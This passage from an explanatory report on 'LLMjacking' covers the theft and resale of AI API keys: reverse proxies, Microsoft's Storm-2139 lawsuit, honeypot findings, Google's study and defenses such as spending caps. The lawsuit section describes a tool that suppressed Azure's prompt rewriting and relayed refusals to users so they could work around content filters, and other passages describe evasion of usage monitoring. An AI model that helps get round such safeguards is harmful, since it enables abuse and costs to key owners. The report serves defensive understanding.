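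None of the money in these calculations came from DeepSeek use. The dollar amounts for individual models add up to within a cent of the proxy's total, and the token counts match as closely as their rounding allows. Rounding could hide about half a million DeepSeek tokens, or some 30 average requests out of 132,651. Sysdig doesn't date the capture, so the proxy may not have offered DeepSeek yet. Its customers may also have preferred Claude and GPT-4o when all of them cost the same $30.

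This proxy was probably much busier than most. Sysdig singled it out for its heavy use, and it alone handled nearly as many tokens as the "more than 2 billion tokens" Sysdig reports for all the proxies it could observe. The argument from price also depends on which models these customers used. For the same number of tokens, with 3% of them output, DeepSeek-V3 at its promotional price would have cost about $320 for the 4.6 days, or $2,100 a month, which 70 subscribers would have covered.

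## The lawsuit and the larger resellers, February 2025 to November 2026

Sysdig could count the keys on a proxy, but it couldn't see who owned them, including the 55 DeepSeek keys. A provider can identify the owners because it bills every request to a customer. In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that some customers' keys were being used to generate images its rules prohibit, and it concluded that someone had stolen the keys. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, and the court papers became public the next month. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on February 27, names four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to the complaint, the customers whose keys were stolen include companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The complaint gives only Microsoft's side, and its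 claims about the defendants are allegations.

### The case against Storm-2139

Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139 and divides its members into creators, providers and users. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, the creators wrote the tools, the providers adapted and supplied them, often at several levels of service and price, and the users made the images. The complaint, however, accuses only four of the seven alleged users of making harmful images. It says the other three gained access but apparently made nothing that broke the rules.

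The images came from DALL-E, an OpenAI image model that Microsoft offers through Azure. Users typed a description into a small application, which passed it to a server running oai-reverse-proxy. The proxy sent the request to Azure with a stolen key, saved the picture and returned it. The application tried to stop Azure from rewriting prompts to make them safer, and it told users when Azure had refused one. Microsoft argues that this feedback helped the defendants work out how to get around its filters. The system could remove the data that marks a picture as AI-generated. Microsoft says the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

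Microsoft's announcement says the group collected exposed credentials from public sources, but in its complaint the company says it doesn't know exactly how the defendants got all of the keys. The complaint also says that at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in breached data.

The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the company describes as instrumental to the operation. Once the case was public, people in the group's chat channels began blaming one another, and some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed the lawyers with accusations. One sender described a proxy with more than 3,500 users and accused its operators of stealing keys. The $30 proxy would have needed 4,200 subscribers to cover its use at list price, which is not far above that figure, so a customer base that large might be possible. But the sender may have wanted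 to shift the blame, "users" could include people who paid nothing, and nothing shows that the two proxies were the same.

Microsoft's first claim is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which lets a company sue over unauthorized access if it lost at least $5,000 in a year. Microsoft says its investigation alone cost well over that, and says only that the stolen service was worth more than $5,000. A second claim, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, treats the key system as a lock on copyrighted software. Microsoft also sues under trademark law, the federal racketeering law and two Virginia rules against interfering with other people's property and contracts.

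In its complaint, Microsoft says the defendants created the proxy software specifically to carry requests from the image application to Microsoft's systems. The project's documentation describes a much broader program that works with six providers' services and that people can use to share keys they own. Other parts of the complaint also suggest a general tool, because Microsoft links one defendant to a version adapted for Google's cloud and two others to versions that worked with several companies' models.

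A narrower allegation, that the defendants configured the proxy to send traffic to a list of Azure accounts, is easier to accept. In that case, the configuration and the stolen keys would be specific to the scheme, but the program would be general. The program's developers may still have known how people used it, and the refusal to use AWS accounts that log prompts still looks odd.

Microsoft has dropped its claims against one person in the United States whom it links to the original proxy code, citing the risk of entanglement with possible criminal proceedings. It dropped them "without prejudice", meaning it can sue again, so the dismissal does not settle whether publishing the program was lawful. Microsoft also said that it was preparing criminal referrals to authorities in the United States and abroad, who may decide not to bring charges.

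### Servers with no key to steal

Resellers have also looked for models they can use without credentials. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a honeypot, or decoy, that the company Pillar Security ran in December 2025 and January 2026. The honeypot imitated AI servers that their owners had accidentally left open to the internet.

Companies run servers like these to use a downloaded model on their own machines instead of paying a provider by the token. If the owner doesn't require a login, anyone who finds the server can send it prompts, using up computing time and leaving the owner with a slower machine or a higher bill for rented hardware. The hardware limits the loss because it can produce only so many tokens an hour, whereas charges on a stolen cloud key can grow until the key reaches a quota or someone cancels it.

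According to Pillar, a network of automated scanners looks for exposed servers, a second set of machines tests which models the servers offer and how well they respond, and a marketplace resells access. The tests typically came two to eight hours after public scanning, from infrastructure that Pillar ties to the marketplace. The marketplace offered models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price, advertised on Discord and Telegram, and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal.

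Exposed servers running downloaded models can't explain that whole catalog, because some models, such as Claude, are closed and can't be downloaded. To sell closed models, a marketplace needs keys, accounts or a server that holds someone else's keys. Attackers were searching for such servers at the same time. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 sessions on the security company's decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. According to Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026), 80,469 of these belonged to an 11-day campaign looking for servers that might leak access to commercial models.

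Pillar reports 35,000 attack sessions, but these came from several groups. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign against servers that connect models to files, databases and other tools, and Pillar found no confirmed link between that campaign and the marketplace. It doesn't break down the sessions into scanning, testing and resale. Cohen and Fogel also report an average of 972 sessions a day over 40 days, which would total almost 39,000. The figures would agree if the decoy recorded attacks on only 36 of those days, but Pillar doesn't explain the difference. The figures count attempts on a decoy and don't measure how much access the marketplace sold.

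### Google's study and Jet Night

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on November 2, draws on break-ins that its incident-response business Mandiant investigated during the year. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Google as seeing fraudulent charges "exceeding $100,000 in a single day", and totals that reached $1 million at some organizations before they cut off the access.

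A loss of $100,000 in a day is more than twice Brucato's worst case of $46,080 and more than 50 times the roughly $1,750 a day that Permiso's bait key cost. But these are Google's most expensive cases. *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) points out that Google gives no number of incidents or victims and no total loss, so nobody can calculate an average. Duggan also mentions a nonprofit whose stolen key was used to run up about $600,000 in usage over three weeks, or roughly $29,000 a day. This suggests that very large losses are not confined to Google's cases.

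Google calls the resellers "LLM mixers". A mixer is a gateway that combines stolen access from many sources and sells it to subscribers. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* adds that the operators pool credentials, meter each customer's use and hide where requests come from. An oai-reverse-proxy server with a stolen key pool did much the same in 2024, so the technique isn't new. There is better evidence of change in how the groups organize. In one investigation, Google saw two separate groups working together to break into a company's AI systems and make money from them.

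Jet Night, the mixer with the clearest public price, advertised an unlimited plan for about $60 a month. Duggan puts comparable legitimate plans at $100 to $250. Google believes that Jet Night depends on stolen keys to make a profit, and it points to a victim, an unnamed organization that was charged nearly $1 million for use that went through Jet Night. Without that victim, the argument from price would be no stronger than it was for the $30 proxy.

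Press accounts differ on how this sum relates to a burst of more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours. Duggan attributes both the calls and the cost to Jet Night, as does Antipov (2026) in the Russian report *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* ("Half a million requests in eight hours"). Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports the calls and the million dollars separately and doesn't name the service. The link between Jet Night and the million-dollar bill is therefore fairly well supported, but the whole bill may not have built up in those eight hours.

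A loss of nearly $1 million in eight hours is doubtful. A million dollars for 500,000 calls is $2 a call, while the average request on the $30 proxy cost about 16 cents by the software's count. At Claude 3 Opus's old input price, $2 would buy more than 130,000 tokens, about eight times the length of that proxy's average request. Coding agents can send requests that long, so the figure is possible. But if a victim had lost that much in eight hours, Google probably wouldn't have chosen "exceeding $100,000 in a single day" to show how fast charges can grow. The burst was more likely part of a longer period of theft.

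Nearly $1 million also equals more than 16,000 monthly payments of $60. Google's figure is the cost to one victim, so it doesn't show how many customers Jet Night had or what they paid in total.

Some victims had never used the services they were billed for. Marc David (2026), in *LLMjacking: Why Cheap Unlimited AI Is a Red Flag*, notes that intruders switched on services such as Bedrock or Google's Gemini themselves. Sysdig had already found a key checker in 2025 that could activate Anthropic's models in an AWS account, but in the Google cases intruders ran up large bills by activating services this way.

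### Automated hacking, and DeepSeek in 2026

Buyers in 2024 mostly wanted to chat with the models, but by 2026 some sellers were also targeting hackers. In October, the security company Bitsight described an automated hacking tool that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys, so the keys' owners pay for attacks on other people's systems. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports the seller's claim of 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which Bitsight could not verify. The seller's advertisement shows that someone is trying to sell such a tool, but not how many people use it or how well it works.

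Bitsight also found in the same study that criminal forums mentioned models with published weights, such as DeepSeek and GLM, much more often between February and August 2026. People who run these models on rented servers don't need a provider's key, and no provider can read their prompts or close their account. The need for expensive hardware was a good reason to look for hosted access to DeepSeek in early 2025, but anyone with enough skill and money can rent the hardware and run the model themselves.

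The 2026 accounts offer little evidence that resellers still sold DeepSeek access. Pillar's overview counts more than 30 providers without naming them, and Duggan says that Google names no specific model. The attackers GreyNoise observed checked whether servers had DeepSeek-R1, among other models, but this doesn't show that anyone sold access to it. The closest evidence is for GLM, which one reseller in Bitsight's study sold for $0.053 per million input tokens, about 95% below the official price of $1.12.

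That price shows that people resell models that are already cheap, so a market for DeepSeek access is plausible too. It doesn't show theft, because anyone may host a model with published weights and set their own price, although a 95% discount is hard to explain by efficiency alone.

### What would have stopped these thefts

Secret scanning searches code for credentials that programmers have left in by mistake, which are the oldest source of stolen keys. It could have caught the keys that the Discord member found on Replit in 2023 and those that one of Google's groups collected from GitHub. It would not have helped the owner of the Laravel server in Brucato's report, because the attackers broke in and took credentials from a running machine.

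Short-lived credentials make a theft less valuable, however it happens. Microsoft advises customers to move important systems from API keys to its sign-in service, or at least to regenerate their keys regularly. An operator can't easily build a key pool from credentials that expire after an hour. But at the rate of the burst in Google's study, a thief could still make more than 60,000 calls in that hour. Some of the intruders in that study also got far enough into an account to create new keys, so the expiry of the first credential would not have shut them out.

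A spending cap limits the damage even when nobody has noticed the theft. At $100,000 a day, a thief would reach a $1,000 cap in about 15 minutes if the system counted charges as they arose. Charges can appear hours late, as they did for the man whose AWS bill was normally $2 a month, so limits on requests or tokens may work faster. The limit has to cover the whole organization, because one of Google's groups kept creating and deleting temporary accounts to get around per-account limits. Once a thief has used up the allowance, however, the owner's own programs stop working too. DeepSeek's prepaid balances work much the same way.

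Usage alerts are weaker because someone has to see them and act. They work well for sudden bursts, such as the 61,000 requests in three hours that Sysdig recorded in 2024. They are much less likely to catch an operator who spreads use thinly over many keys. Google found that one group tested stolen keys with requests so small that the victim's detection tools missed them.

Companies can also block AI services in cloud accounts that don't need them, and treat any attempt to switch one on as a break-in. Sugue and Duggan both list treating such attempts as break-ins among Google's recommendations. This suits victims who had never used these services, since they would be warned before most of the charges built up. A block would have stopped the intruders unless they had enough control of the account to remove it. Restricting each key to particular models helps in fewer cases. A key that worked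 only with text models would have been useless to Storm-2139's image application, though a chat proxy could still have used it.

These measures do little for the kind of server that Pillar's decoy imitated, which has no key to leak and often no per-token charge to cap. Cohen and Fogel advise owners to require a login on every model server and to check that internal servers can't be reached from the internet. A scanner might still find a server that requires a login, but couldn't use the model without a valid credential.
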